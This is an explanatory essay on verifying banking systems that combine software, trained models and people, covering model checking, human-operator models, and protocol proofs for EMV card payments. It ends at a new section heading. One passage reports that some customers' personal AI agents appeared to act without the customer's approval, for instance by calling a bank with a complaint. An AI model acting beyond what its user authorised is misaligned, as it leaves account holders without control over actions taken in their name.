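# Verifying systems of people and AI, and why bank identity checks and cyber defences are hard to certify

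## What it means to verify a system of people and machines

In computer science, verification means showing that a system meets a stated requirement in every situation that a model of the system allows. The techniques come from formal methods, a branch of computer science that treats programs and circuits as mathematical objects and proves things about them. Chip designers use these techniques routinely, and programmers use them to find bugs and security holes. They work best when the design is fixed and fully known, as with a circuit diagram or a program. A bank's defence against fraud includes such programs, but it also includes models trained on data, customers whom strangers can manipulate, and staff who review alerts. We can still ask whether such a system is correct, but we have to answer in parts.

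### System, environment, specification

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) sets out the usual form of a verification problem. A verification tool takes a model of the system, *S*, a model of its environment, *E*, and a specification, φ (phi). The environment is everything outside the system that acts on it, which for a bank's software means customers, staff and attackers. The specification is a precise statement of what the system must always or never do. On a lecture slide, Seshia asks whether *S* ∥ *E* satisfies φ, where the two bars mean that the system and environment run together, each reacting to the other. The tool returns yes, sometimes with a proof, or no, usually with a counterexample, which is a sequence of steps that ends in a violation.

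A payment program might record three yes-or-no facts about each payment: whether the customer has passed an identity check, whether anyone has edited the payee or amount since that check, and whether the money has gone. These give at most eight combinations. *S* is the program, which releases a payment on confirmation if the customer has passed the check. *E* is whoever holds the phone, who may request, edit and confirm in any order until the money goes. φ is the rule that the program never releases a payment whose details have changed since the check. A model checker, a tool that searches every reachable state for a violation, starts from a fresh payment and tries every move. It finds this path: request 50 pounds for a plumber, pass the check, change the payee, confirm. One added line of code fixes this by making any edit cancel the check. On the next run, the model checker visits every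 reachable state, finds no violation, and returns yes.

That yes covers every order of moves, including orders no tester would have thought of, but it depends on *E*. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) explains that engineers write the environment down to make their assumptions about it explicit. Nothing in the example lets the person with the phone alter the bank's database, so the proof gives no protection against someone who can. The traditional remedy is to add moves to the model that the real environment doesn't allow, since a rule that holds with the extra moves also holds without them.

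Seshia and colleagues doubt that this remedy carries over to settings such as city traffic. It may be impossible even to list the relevant variables there, and a model that allows too wide a range of behaviour produces so many spurious bug reports that it is no longer useful. Banks have a similar problem. If the model lets customers do anything at all, it will include a customer who gives a thief the phone and the PIN and then looks into the camera for the identity check, and no payment rule can prevent that theft. If the model is narrower, somebody has to decide which human behaviour to leave out, and on what evidence.

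### Verification, validation, testing and certification

The search for an edited payee is verification in the strict sense, which uses a proof or exhaustive search to establish that a system follows a precise rule. The official definition is looser. The *verification* entry of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adopts wording from international quality standards, under which verification is confirmation by objective evidence that a system fulfils its specified requirements. Test results would count as such evidence, but they do not settle whether a system can ever break a rule, as strict verification is meant to.

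Validation checks whether the requirements themselves, as well as the system, fit the real purpose. According to SEBoK, an online reference work for systems engineers, verification shows that "the system was built right" (*Verification (glossary)*), and validation shows that "the right system was built" (*Validation (glossary)*).

Fortune (2024) reports that an employee in the Hong Kong office of the design firm Arup joined a video call with deepfakes, AI-made imitations, of the finance chief and other colleagues. He put aside his initial suspicions and sent the fraudsters 25.6 million US dollars in 15 transfers. All 15 would have satisfied a specification that only an authorised employee may send the firm's money. A commentary in Fortune (2026) describes the same pattern among bank customers, where fraudsters persuade account holders to authorise payments and existing safeguards often have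 no effect. Proving more theorems about the software would not help, because the rule does not address whether the authorised person has been deceived.

Testing means running the system on chosen cases and recording what happens. A bank might run 10,000 recorded login attempts through its face check and count the mistakes. The count is evidence of how the check handles those recordings and, with some statistics, similar attempts. Testing can also be combined with formal methods by using tools to generate test cases from a formal specification. Seshia and colleagues note that such tests raise the level of assurance, even though they do not amount to a proof.

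Certification is a formal judgment by a responsible body that the evidence for a system is good enough for a stated use. The Kantara Initiative certifies identity services against published criteria that follow NIST's identity guidelines. Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision* reported new criteria in July 2026, almost a year after NIST revised the guidelines. The new criteria added a requirement on injection attacks, in which an attacker feeds a fake image into the data stream behind the camera. A certificate under the older criteria is therefore poor evidence that a service resists that attack, even if the assessors were careful.

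Bank documents also use "verification" and "validation" in other senses. In NIST's *Glossary* for digital identity, "verification" means confirming that an applicant is who they claim to be, and "validation" means checking that their documents and details are genuine. "Identity check" is a safer name for either. Engineers sometimes swap the terms as well. NIST's *independent verification and validation* entry, for example, uses "verify" for confirming that the requirements are correctly defined and "validate" for confirming that the system implements them.

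### A bank's payment system

A customer, or an employee of a business customer, requests a payment in the bank's app. A face or voice check compares a fresh sample with one the bank already holds. A liveness check tests whether the sample comes from a live person present at the time rather than a photograph or recording. A trained model then scores the payment for risk. An analyst releases or holds payments with high scores, and the rest go through immediately.

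A second loop guards the bank's own network. Security software watches traffic and logins, and AI agents follow up on what it finds. These agents are AI systems that act through software tools, and they can block an account or disconnect a machine from the network.

All of this uses existing technology. The Dallas Fed, one of the regional banks of the US central bank, describes how banks pool data on suspicious behaviour under a law that shields them from liability, use it to update their AI detection models, and freeze accounts or stop fraudulent payments in real time. All the major US banks use AI agents in payments and other businesses, according to Hindustan Times' *US banks tighten AI agent controls after OpenAI and Hugging Face incidents* (November 2026). The voice check is the most doubtful part, because NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), written for US federal agencies,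 forbid voice comparison as a way of logging in.

The example system has to meet three requirements:

- Authority: no payment leaves without the account holder's authority for that amount and that payee.
- Access: the system does not lock genuine customers out.
- Continuity: an automatic defence does not itself stop the service.

None of them mentions a face, a voice or a risk score. This follows the advice of Seshia and colleagues to specify the behaviour of the whole system rather than that of the learned component. Their example is a self-driving car that must keep a minimum distance from every object. An engineer can state that rule exactly without defining mathematically what a pedestrian looks like, which may be impossible.

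Authority is hard to establish. A phone's camera can capture its owner's face while the owner is doing something else, so NIST does not accept a face alone as a sign that someone meant to log in, and requires a deliberate act such as pressing a button. Pressing the button shows an intention to log in, but not that the customer has seen a particular amount and payee and agreed to both.

Customers' own AI agents complicate the matter further. In October 2026 CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* reported that customers of large US banks were breaking the terms of service by giving their passwords to personal agents that the banks had not vetted. Some agents appeared to have acted without the customer's approval, for instance by calling the bank with a complaint. But a banking source quoted in Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts*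 cautioned that such activity is not automatically unauthorised if the account holder shared the login. There were no confirmed reports of customers losing money this way. Still, anyone writing φ must decide whether sharing a password authorises an agent to make payments, only to view the account, or to do neither. Citi bars outside agents from logging in or moving money, but lets customers authorise limited access to their information through approved providers. A transfer that Citi would count as a violation could be correct under a more permissive rule.

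### Why authority and access conflict

A bank that refused every payment would never breach the authority requirement, and a bank that accepted everyone would never lock a customer out. Real banks sit somewhere between, and in a face check the position comes down to one number. The trained model produces a similarity score *s*, and the software accepts the person if *s* reaches a threshold *t*. Two errors are possible. False acceptance lets an impostor through, and false rejection turns a genuine person away:

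false acceptance rate = P(*s* ≥ *t*, given an impostor)

false rejection rate = P(*s* < *t*, given the genuine customer)

Raising *t* can lower the false acceptance rate but never raise it, and can raise the false rejection rate but never lower it. A better camera or model may improve both rates, but with given equipment the bank has to choose which rate to prioritise.

For a single comparison, NIST requires at most one false match in 10,000 and recommends fewer than 5 percent false non-matches. The false-match figure applies to impostors who make no effort to imitate anyone. At a bank with a million genuine attempts a day, a false non-match rate of 5 percent would mean 50,000 refusals. If customers got a second try and the two tries were independent, only 0.25 percent, or 2,500, would fail both. The real gain is smaller because poor light or an old reference picture can spoil both tries.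 An impostor also gets the second try, which roughly doubles the chance of a false match, to two in 10,000.

The conflict arises even without machine learning. NIST also requires a service to disable a means of login after 100 consecutive failed attempts. Against a six-digit code, 100 guesses succeed about once in 10,000 times, so the limit serves authority. But it also lets an attacker lock a customer out by deliberately guessing wrongly 100 times. NIST's suggested countermeasures include a test for bots before each attempt and waiting times that grow with the number of failures, from 30 seconds to as much as an hour. These slow an attacker down, but they also delay a customer who has merely forgotten a password.

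### When the defence stops the service

An outage at Cloudflare, a company that carries and filters web traffic for other firms, suggests that the continuity requirement deserves attention alongside fraud. Cloudflare uses a trained model to score each request for signs that a bot sent it, and refreshes the file listing the model's input features every few minutes. Cloudflare (2025) traces the outage to a change in database permissions on 18 November 2025, which made a query return duplicate rows and doubled the size of the file. The software that read the file normally used about 60 features and had room for 200. The new file exceeded that limit, and the program crashed. Much of the traffic passing through Cloudflare's network failed for about three hours.

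Machines with an older version of the software did not crash but gave every request a bot score of zero, so customers who had set rules to block bots turned away many genuine visitors. One faulty file therefore breached continuity on some machines and access on others. The engineers first suspected an attack, but the fault was in ordinary code around the trained model.

Hindustan Times reported that banks are reviewing "kill switches" that would disconnect a malfunctioning AI agent. Shutting an agent down can disrupt work such as fraud detection, so the banks are also testing backup processes to take over.

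### Safety without physical injury

A payment system's failures can affect many people who had no say in its design. They injure nobody directly, though, and people usually speak of safety where a failure can injure someone, as in aircraft or medical devices. On 16 November 2026 a software bug at JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, delayed transactions for hours. Customers struggled to reach their accounts, withdraw money and complete payments, according to Outlook India's *JPMorgan Chase Outage*, which also cites an FBI official who traced the problem to a software release that morning. Business Standard's *What we know about the online banking disruption affecting US customers* explains that customers of other banks were affected too, because payments to or from Chase could slow even when the other bank's systems were working.

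Chase had transactions posting normally by that evening, so the comparison with a plane crash is limited. Money sent to a fraudster is harder to recover. NIST's *validation* entry already covers this kind of harm, since one of its definitions includes showing that a system in use can protect its owners' assets and "minimize or contain asset loss".

### Code, trained models and people

The parts of the payment system call for different kinds of evidence.

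| Part of the system | Kind | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Payment rules, the comparison with the threshold, counters of failed attempts, agents' access permissions | Ordinary code | Proof or exhaustive search |
| Face and voice comparison, liveness check, risk score, an AI agent's choice of action | Trained model | Error rates measured on samples, with proof for some narrow properties |
| Customer, employee, analyst, attacker | Person | Observation and experiment, and assumptions stated openly |

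Some components belong to more than one row. A face check combines a trained model, which produces a score, with a line of code that compares the score with *t*. An AI agent is a trained model whose actions pass through ordinary software. The analyst is also hard to place, because Seshia and colleagues allow people to belong to the environment, the system, or both. The choice makes little difference to the mathematics, since the tool examines *S* and *E* together, but it matters to the bank because it marks the limit of what its engineers can fix. They can rewrite a payment rule, but they can only train an analyst and then assume something about how she will decide.

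The authority requirement involves all three kinds. A model checker can establish that money leaves only after the software has recorded a passed check and a confirmation of the same amount and payee. The bank relies on a trained model to tell whether the person who passed the check was the account holder, and it can offer a measured error rate for that model, such as one false match in 10,000 under particular test conditions. The account holder may also have confirmed the payment while a fraudster on the phone explained which button to press. The software's records would look normal, so the bank would have to study its customers to find out how often this happens.

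## Modelling the human operator

A model checker can only search what its model contains, so an engineer who wants to include a person must describe them as a set of possible actions. In the payment example, whoever held the phone could request, edit and confirm in any order. That crude model was enough to find the edited payee. An analyst who reviews held payments is harder to model. She follows a procedure most of the time, sometimes makes mistakes, and acts on what she thinks the screen means. Most worked examples of such models come from medicine, aviation and driving, where misunderstanding a machine can be fatal.

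### A console with two modes

Suppose a bank's analyst has two held payments queued on a console. In single-case mode, pressing Enter releases the next payment, and in batch mode it releases the whole queue. The screen does not show the mode. The console locks if nobody touches it for a few minutes. When unlocked, it restores the last mode used, which the programmers took to mean the mode in which somebody last pressed Enter. The bank requires the analyst to review each payment before releasing it.

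A state is a complete snapshot of the model. This invented console needs four variables: the current mode, the saved mode, the number of cases reviewed (0, 1 or 2) and the number released (0, 1 or 2). They give 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 36 combinations. A transition is a rule that turns one snapshot into the next:

- Reviewing a case adds one to the number reviewed, up to two.
- A mode key sets the current mode to single or batch.
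- Enter adds one to the number released in single mode, or sets it to two in batch mode. It also saves the current mode.
- A timeout copies the saved mode into the current mode.

The analyst reviews cases in queue order and the console releases them in the same order, so the bank's rule reduces to a comparison of two numbers. Engineers write it in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of states:

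G (released ≤ reviewed)

G, for "globally", means that the condition holds in every state of every possible run. Another operator, F, means that something eventually happens, so F (released = 2) requires the queue to empty. A console with a dead Enter key would satisfy the G rule but break the F rule. A counterexample to a G rule like this one is a finite path ending in a state that breaks the condition, whereas a counterexample to the F rule is an endless run, such as one where the analyst goes home and the console times out again and again. To exclude that run, the engineer has to assume that the analyst comes back and finishes the work.

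The checker starts from the initial state, applies every transition the model allows there, and tests each resulting state against the rule. It adds each new state to a list, records which state it came from, and repeats the procedure from the new state. The model has finitely many states, so the search must end. If it ends without finding a violation, the rule holds in the model. If a state breaks the rule, the checker uses the records to trace the path back to the start and prints it as a counterexample.

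### Any key, a procedure, or a mind

The simplest model of the operator allows any key to be pressed at any time. On the console, this produces a one-move counterexample in which the analyst presses Enter before reviewing anything, a real fault but one unrelated to the modes. Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu (2012), in *Generating phenotypical erroneous human behavior to evaluate human–automation interaction using model checking*, credit this approach with finding every way a person's input could contribute to a failure. They also object that it finds sequences nobody would perform, reveals little about what the operator was trying to do, and is of limited use where the operator can always cause a failure, as a customer can by handing a thief the phone and the PIN.

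A task model restricts the modelled operator to following a procedure. Human factors engineers, who study how people use equipment, already write such procedures when they design displays and training. Bolton, Siminiceanu and Bass (2011), in *A Systematic Approach to Model Checking Human–Automation Interaction Using Task Analytic Models*, turned these procedures into input for a model checker. Their language, the Enhanced Operator Function Model (EOFM), breaks a goal into activities and then into single actions such as a key press. An activity can have conditions for starting, repeating and finishing. Nine decomposition operators specify how its parts combine. For example, the person may have to do all of them in a fixed order, do exactly one, or do any number at the same time.

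At the console, the analyst's goal is to empty the queue. This goal repeats while cases remain and has two subgoals, reviewing and releasing. When she releases cases depends on the mode she thinks she is in. She presses Enter after reviewing the next case if she thinks the console is in single-case mode, and after reviewing all the cases if she thinks it is in batch mode.

A translator program gives every activity and action a variable with three possible values: ready, executing and done. It writes the transitions between these values in the language of the Symbolic Analysis Laboratory, a set of model-checking tools. Two yes-or-no variables make the operator and the machine take turns, so that the operator cannot press a key before the interface is ready. The model checker processes the variables that describe the operator in the same way as any others.

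A cognitive model derives a person's actions from their goals, beliefs and view of the display. *Using Task Analytic Behavior Modeling, Erroneous Human Behavior Generation, and Formal Methods* (Bolton, 2010) reviews the programmable user models that Blandford, Curzon and other researchers used to study vending machines and cash machines. These models can produce mistakes that nobody wrote into them. For example, a simulated customer whose goal is a snack may walk away once it drops and forget any remaining step. Experts and novices can be given different knowledge and therefore make different errors. But the engineer has to build in each mental mechanism, and the model misses errors that arise from mechanisms left out.

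### Mode confusion

Mode confusion means the operator has lost track of which mode the machine is in. Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, in *Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, trace it to interfaces that give too little feedback and to operators who misunderstand how the automation works. The operator may then take an action that is wrong for the actual mode or omit a necessary one.

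To look for it on the console, the engineer adds one variable to the task model, the mode that the analyst assumes. This is already a small piece of a cognitive model, and it doubles the number of combinations to 72. A mode key changes both the actual and the assumed mode, but a timeout changes only the actual one. Suppose the previous queue went out in batch mode and the analyst has since chosen single-case mode. The checker finds this path:

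| Step | Event | Actual mode | Assumed mode | Reviewed | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A new queue arrives | Single | Single | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | The analyst reviews the first case | Single | Single | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | She takes a phone call, and the console times out and restores batch mode | Batch | Single | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | She presses Enter to release the first case | Batch | Single | 1 | 2 |

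The analyst followed her procedure, and the software did what its programmers intended. The second payment left without a review all the same.

Having the timeout leave the mode unchanged fixes the problem only if the analyst remembers her mode over lunch. If the console always returns to single-case mode, the rule holds even when she forgets. The saved mode is then unnecessary, which leaves 36 combinations. The search reaches 18 of them and finds no violation. An analyst who thinks she is in batch mode may be annoyed when only one payment goes through, but she will have reviewed that payment.

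This repair still relies on her to review a case before she presses Enter. A stronger repair makes Enter skip any case without a recorded review. The engineer can now drop the task model, keep the original timeout, and let the operator press anything in any order. The search reaches 24 states and finds no violation.

But the rule itself has a gap of the kind that validation is meant to find. It would let the console release a payment that the analyst had reviewed and judged fraudulent, so the bank probably wants "approved" instead of "reviewed".

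### A driver who misreads his car

In their 2011 paper, Bolton and colleagues applied EOFM to a driver with a simple cruise control who is approaching a traffic light and may meet traffic merging from a ramp. The model divides the road into seven positions and the car's speed into stopped, slow, moderate and fast. Separate task models cover keeping to a chosen speed, dealing with merging traffic and responding to the light. The rule to be verified was that the car is never moving when it reaches the intersection on a red light.

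The checker returned a seven-step counterexample. The driver sets the cruise control at moderate speed and takes his foot off the pedal. He accelerates to get ahead of a merging car. The light turns yellow, so he releases the pedal to roll to a stop. The car slows, as he expects, and he does nothing more. But the cruise control is still on, and it carries the car through the red light at moderate speed.

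Bolton and colleagues added a dashboard light that shows whether the cruise control is on, and the rule then held. They also changed the driver's task model so that he checks the light before acting, and the proof depends on his doing so every time. The original finding also depended on an assumption, that the driver cannot remember switching the cruise control on and has to infer it from the pedal and the car's deceleration. The researchers acknowledge that the search would not have found the problem if they had given him that memory, so the badly designed car would have passed the check.

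This was a small model. The checker covered its 11,964 states in 0.77 seconds, according to Bolton, Zheng and colleagues (2016) in *Improving the scalability of formal human–automation interaction verification analyses*.

### A pump that was too large to check

In *Building a Formal Model of a Human-interactive System*, Bolton and Bass modelled the Baxter Ipump, a hospital device that lets patients give themselves pain medication within limits that staff program into it. The pump has eight buttons and a small screen, and they began with an operator who could press any button at any time.

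The checker saves memory by storing each set of states as a compact graph, called a binary decision diagram, instead of listing the states one by one. Translating the pump model into this form took more than 24 hours. The search that followed ran out of memory on a machine with 16 gigabytes.

Much of the difficulty came from the values staff can enter for doses, rates and delays, each of which could run up to 99,999 in the first model. Bolton and Bass capped every value at its true maximum and stored decimals as whole numbers. They then cut the possible prescriptions to a few and removed the choice of units, the priming of the tube, the delivery of the initial dose, the security lock and its code, and the screen blanking after three seconds without input. Processing the reduced model took 5.9 hours, including 5.4 for the translation.

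Each cut also removed something that a nurse might get wrong. The blank screen closely resembles the console's timeout, so an engineer who simplified the console in the same way would have removed the timeout and the fault with it.

### Operators who make mistakes

A proof based on a task model doesn't cover a person who departs from the procedure. In the 2012 study, Bolton and colleagues modified their translator to add departures automatically. The translator replaces each action with a small structure that lets the operator perform the correct action, omit it, repeat it, or perform any other action available on the interface. These error categories come from Erik Hollnagel's classification of errors by what an observer would see. A counter limits the number of errors in each run. Without a limit, the operator could do anything, and the task model would no longer restrict the search.

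The test case was a radiation therapy machine that loosely resembles the Therac-25, which killed several patients in the 1980s. The test machine's electron-beam mode treats shallow tissue, while its x-ray mode uses a current about 100 times greater, with a spreader in the beam's path to weaken the radiation. The machine must never fire at x-ray power with the spreader out of place.

The rule held as long as the operator made no errors. With one error allowed, the checker found a path in which an operator who wants the electron beam presses X instead of E. She notices the wrong treatment data on the screen, goes back, presses E, confirms and fires. By then the spreader has moved out of the way, but the power has not yet come down from the x-ray level. The slip would have been harmless if she had pressed the keys more slowly after correcting it. The researchers changed the machine so that the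 beam is not ready until the power is right, and the rule then held with up to four errors.

In *Generating Erroneous Human Behavior from Strategic Knowledge in Task Models*, Bolton and Bass returned to the infusion pump, this time modelling lapses of attention that make the nurse skip, repeat or wrongly start a whole activity. To keep the model manageable, they recorded each programmed value only as correct or incorrect. With one lapse, the nurse forgets to set the delay between doses, accepts the wrong value already on the screen, and starts the treatment. They tried two repairs, one in which the pump cannot start until someone has reviewed the prescription and one in which the hospital trains its staff always to review it.

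| System | Errors allowed | Rule | States visited | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation machine | 0 | Holds | 1,648 | 0.90 s |
| Radiation machine | 1 | Fails | Not given | 44.11 s |
| Radiation machine, repaired | 1 | Holds | 114,708 | 47.06 s |
| Pump | 0 | Holds | 4,072,083 | 2 min 46 s |
| Pump | 1 | Fails | 1,591,373 | 1 min 10 s |
| Pump that enforces a review | 1 | Holds | 43,033,617 | 23 min 41 s |
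| Pump that enforces a review | 2 | Fails | 98,736,453 | 32 min 19 s |
| Pump with staff trained to review | 1 | Holds | 44,532,648 | 30 min 14 s |
| Pump with staff trained to review | 2 | Fails | 3,655,441 | 1 min 48 s |

Both pump repairs work if there is only one lapse, but can fail if there are two. Bolton and Bass considered part of the behaviour in the two-lapse counterexamples somewhat unrealistic, so a hospital might reasonably accept either repair. That decision depends on a judgment about nurses that cannot come from model checking. The console repair in which Enter skips unreviewed cases is stronger because it works however many mistakes the analyst makes.

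### State explosion

The radiation model grew from 1,648 states to 114,708, about 70 times as many, in a version that allowed a single error and described a slightly different machine. This is the state-explosion problem, in which each new variable multiplies the number of combinations. If the console's analyst could take cases in any order, every case would need its own "reviewed" and "released" variables, which have four possible combinations. With the two mode variables included, a queue of 20 cases would then have 4²¹ combinations, or about 4.4 trillion.

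Modelling some kinds of error takes more computing resources than modelling others. In the small benchmarks of the 2012 study, the number of states grew exponentially with the number of single-action errors, and one test with 16 available actions and eight errors exceeded the computer's memory. In Bolton and Bass's benchmarks for lapses of attention, the growth was roughly linear.

A better encoding can make the model much smaller and faster to check. The original translator kept a variable for every activity and every action in a task, whereas the 2016 version works out the status of most activities from their actions. In an artificial test with ten tasks, Bolton and colleagues cut the model from 740 billion states to 73,728, and the running time from almost 12 hours to 1.6 seconds. The pump model shrank from 4,072,083 states to 15,388. The number of states still grew exponentially with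 the number of tasks, but according to the fitted curves each additional task multiplied it by about 2.5 instead of about 12.

State counts therefore depend on the encoding as much as on the machine, so comparing them between papers requires care. The 2016 paper lists 31,968 states for a Therac-25 model under the original translator, while the 2012 paper lists 1,648 for an operator who makes no errors.

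Continuous quantities are a separate obstacle. Bolton and colleagues say that techniques that handle them directly can manage only about half a dozen variables. A model of an analyst's work would normally represent a fraud model's risk score as "high" or "low", and would not include how often the score is wrong.

### Frequencies and learned models

In all of these models a human action is either possible or impossible. Probabilistic model checking gives transitions a probability and computes how likely a violation is. Take the original console, with invented figures. A timeout interrupts one queue in ten after the first review, the saved mode is batch half the time, and on one return in five the analyst presses Enter without first pressing a mode key. If these events are independent, the chance of an unreviewed release is

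0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.01

for each queue. Over 100 independent queues, the chance of at least one such release is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. The bank's rule changes form too, since it now sets a limit on the probability of ever reaching a bad state.

Some choices should not have a fixed probability, because nobody knows it or because an opponent makes the choice. A Markov decision process can leave these choices open while assigning probabilities to the others, and the checker reports the worst case over all the ways the open choices could go. If an outsider can keep the analyst on the phone until the console locks, the probability of a timeout rises from 0.1 to 1, and the risk for each queue rises from 1 percent to 10 percent.

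The bank could estimate the other figures from its logs. If analysts returned from a timeout 2,000 times and pressed Enter straight away 400 of those times, the estimate is 0.2, give or take about 0.02. A learning program can also build the whole finite-state model from such logs. One method starts with a separate state for each recorded history and merges states that lead to similar continuations. The resulting model might include a state for "just back from a timeout", with its own frequencies, even if no engineer had thought of it.

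Other learning algorithms use queries about which sequences of actions can occur. Bolton and colleagues suggest that one of them, L*, might find a smaller equivalent of a task model that an engineer has already written. L* can get consistent answers to thousands of queries from a written model, but an analyst couldn't answer that many consistently, so a model of her has to be based mainly on what she happened to do.

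With a model of the operator, an engineer can also compute a safe design instead of checking a finished one, a method called controller synthesis. The program first marks every state that breaks the rule. It then marks every state from which the operator or the environment can reach a marked state whatever the machine does, and repeats this step until it finds no more. The resulting design allows the machine only moves that never lead to a marked state.

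Suppose the console's software can restore either mode after a timeout, but cannot detect which mode the analyst thinks she is in. If it restores batch mode when she has reviewed only one case and thinks she is in single-case mode, her next Enter breaks the rule. The synthesised design may therefore restore batch mode only after she has reviewed both cases. This is less restrictive than always returning to single-case mode, and equally safe in the model.

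### Behaviour outside the model

The main objection to all this work, as with the payment program, is that the proof covers only the behaviour included in the model. Bolton and colleagues call this the problem of model validity.

Generating errors is a partial answer because it finds sequences that the engineer did not foresee. The one found in the radiation study was very similar to a real fault in the Therac-25. But the 2012 method leaves out errors of timing, such as acting too early or too late. The checker also abandons a path if the operator reaches a situation for which the task model has no instruction. As Bolton and colleagues note, a real person might try another method, start again or move on to something else. An analyst facing an unfamiliar type of alert is in this position, and the proof does not cover what she does next.

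Learned models also cover things people did that no engineer imagined, but they can miss rare behaviour. If an action never occurred in 2,000 returns from a timeout, its true rate could still be as high as about 0.15 percent, at 95 percent confidence. With 100 returns a day, that would be about once a week. The action is impossible in a learned model that has no transition for it, so a controller synthesised from that model has no defence against it.

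The most useful reply is to base the proof on fewer assumptions about people. Bolton and colleagues suggest first checking the rules that must hold whatever people do, using a modelled operator who can do anything. They would then add task models for the rules that depend on human behaviour, and generated errors after that. On the console, the Enter key that skips unreviewed cases passes at the first stage, so the accuracy of the task model doesn't matter for that rule. But the bank has to measure whether the analyst read a case before she marked it as reviewed.

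Authority over a payment is harder to secure this way, because the software must eventually accept the customer's confirmation. Error generation does not help much either, because a customer coached by a fraudster may follow the procedure correctly.

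## Proving authentication protocols that depend on people

When a customer confirms a payment in her bank's app, the bank receives only data, from which it must decide whether she sent it and which payment she meant. An authentication protocol is the agreed sequence of messages that lets the bank decide. Researchers can prove many properties of such protocols, even when an attacker can interfere with every message, and some proofs now allow for customers who make mistakes.

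### Messages as symbols

Suppose the customer's phone and the bank share a secret key, *k*, and exchange three messages for each payment:

1. The phone sends the payee and the amount.
2. The bank replies with *n*, a random number it has never used before.
3. The phone sends back mac(*n*, *k*).

The last item is a message authentication code, a short tag that only a holder of *k* can compute. The bank also holds *k*, so it computes the tag itself and pays if the two tags match.

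To analyse this invented protocol, a researcher treats messages as symbolic expressions and ignores the underlying bits. Equations fix what anyone can do with them. Decryption, for example, follows the equation

sdec(senc(*m*, *k*), *k*) = *m*

which recovers a message *m* from its encrypted form by using the key. No equation recovers *m* without the key, so nobody in the model ever guesses a key or breaks a cipher.

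In other respects the attacker is very strong. The Dolev-Yao model, named after the two computer scientists who proposed it in the early 1980s, gives the attacker control of the network. The attacker can read, block, alter and invent messages, and apply any function to whatever they have learned.

The researcher then states what the protocol must achieve. Secrecy means the attacker never learns a given item, such as *k*. Agreement means that whenever the bank accepts a payment, the customer's phone has taken part in the exchange with the same payee and amount. A stricter version, injective agreement, allows only one acceptance for each exchange, so an attacker cannot successfully replay an old confirmation.

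The three-message protocol keeps *k* secret but fails agreement. The tag covers only *n*, so if the attacker changes the payee in the first message, the bank still receives a valid tag and pays the wrong person. Computing the tag over all three items, as mac(⟨*n*, payee, amount⟩, *k*), fixes this.

Tamarin, a verification tool for security protocols, can check this repair by working backwards from a violation. It can't list every state, as a model checker did for the analyst's console, because any number of customers may be paying at once and the attacker can build endlessly many messages. Suppose the bank has accepted a payment to a payee the customer never entered. The bank must have received a matching tag, and whoever computed that tag held *k*. The protocol never sends *k* over the network, so the attacker does not have it, and the tag must have come from the phone. But the phone computes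 tags only for payees the customer has entered. This is a contradiction, so agreement holds for any number of payments.

A Tamarin search can end in three ways, according to lecture slides by David Basin of ETH Zurich, who helped to develop the tool. It can find a consistent violation, which is an attack, or show that none exists, which is a proof. It can also run out of time or memory, and then the user has to supply hints, such as facts that hold throughout every run. Researchers also check that the protocol can finish when nobody attacks it, because a protocol that never accepts a payment would satisfy both secrecy and agreement.

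### The card standard

EMV, named after Europay, Mastercard and Visa, is the standard for chip card payments in shops. Hofmeier, Basin and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, put the number of EMV cards at 12.8 billion.

In *The EMV Standard*, Basin, Sasse and Toro-Pozo (2020) turned a specification of more than 2,000 pages into a Tamarin model. This took more than six months of full-time work, and they used more than 30 logs of real transactions to settle ambiguous passages. Their model treats the card, the shop's terminal and the bank that issued the card as separate parties. Earlier models wrongly merged the terminal with the bank. The card and the bank share a key that the terminal lacks, so the terminal cannot check everything the bank can.

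The attacker in the model controls the link between card and terminal, while the link between terminal and bank is secure. Basin and colleagues tested three main guarantees:

- The bank never declines a payment that the terminal has accepted.
- When the terminal accepts a payment, the card agrees on its details, and so does the bank if the terminal consulted it.
- When the bank accepts a payment, the card and the terminal agree on its details.

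The details include the method of verifying the cardholder, such as a PIN. EMV leaves many such choices open, so the researchers generated 40 configurations, 24 for inserted cards and 16 for contactless ones. Eight did not apply because they combined options that cannot complete a payment. Of the other 32, nine satisfied all the guarantees and 23 failed at least one. The longest analysis took about six hours.

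The most serious failure affected Visa contactless payments above the limit for paying without a PIN. The card sends the terminal an instruction on how to verify the cardholder, but no cryptographic code protected that instruction. A thief could therefore change it so that the terminal treated the customer as already verified on her own phone, when the card had required a PIN. Basin and colleagues confirmed the flaw with their own cards in real shops, in one case for a purchase of about 190 dollars, and reported it to Visa. Under the card industry's rules, the customer is liable for a disputed payment authorised with a PIN, which the researchers consider unjustified if a thief can bypass the PIN.

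Another failure affected payments that a terminal accepts without contacting the bank. In some configurations, the terminal could accept a payment with a false code that only the bank could detect. By the time the bank declined the payment, the customer would have left with the goods. The researchers did not try this in shops because it would have defrauded the merchant.

The fix for Visa requires terminals to ask for the card's digital signature on every payment, check it, and send every payment to the bank for approval. Basin and colleagues proved that all three guarantees then hold. Terminals would need only a software update, and modern cards can already produce the signature. However, the researchers tested more than ten shop terminals, and none used the secure configuration.

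These proofs hold for the terminals in the model, which accept a payment only if the card's cryptographic evidence passes their checks. In *Inducing Authentication Failures to Bypass Credit Card PINs*, Basin, Schaller and Toro-Pozo later found that a real payment can go through even after the check of the card's signature has failed. Any details that the bank's own code does not cover are then unprotected. The 2020 analysis had found no major problem with modern Mastercard cards, but Basin's talk *Getting Electronic Payments Right* describes flaws that let an attacker make high-value purchases with either brand.

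De Ruiter and Poll's older model of EMV had a similar weakness. They reduced about 700 pages to 370 lines of code and assumed that the terminal always chose the same kind of PIN check, so their model missed a flaw that other researchers had already published. Hofmeier and colleagues therefore recommend testing live systems alongside formal analysis. They also note that card companies may knowingly accept some bad payments, because refusing good ones drives customers away and can cost more.

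### From protocol to ceremony

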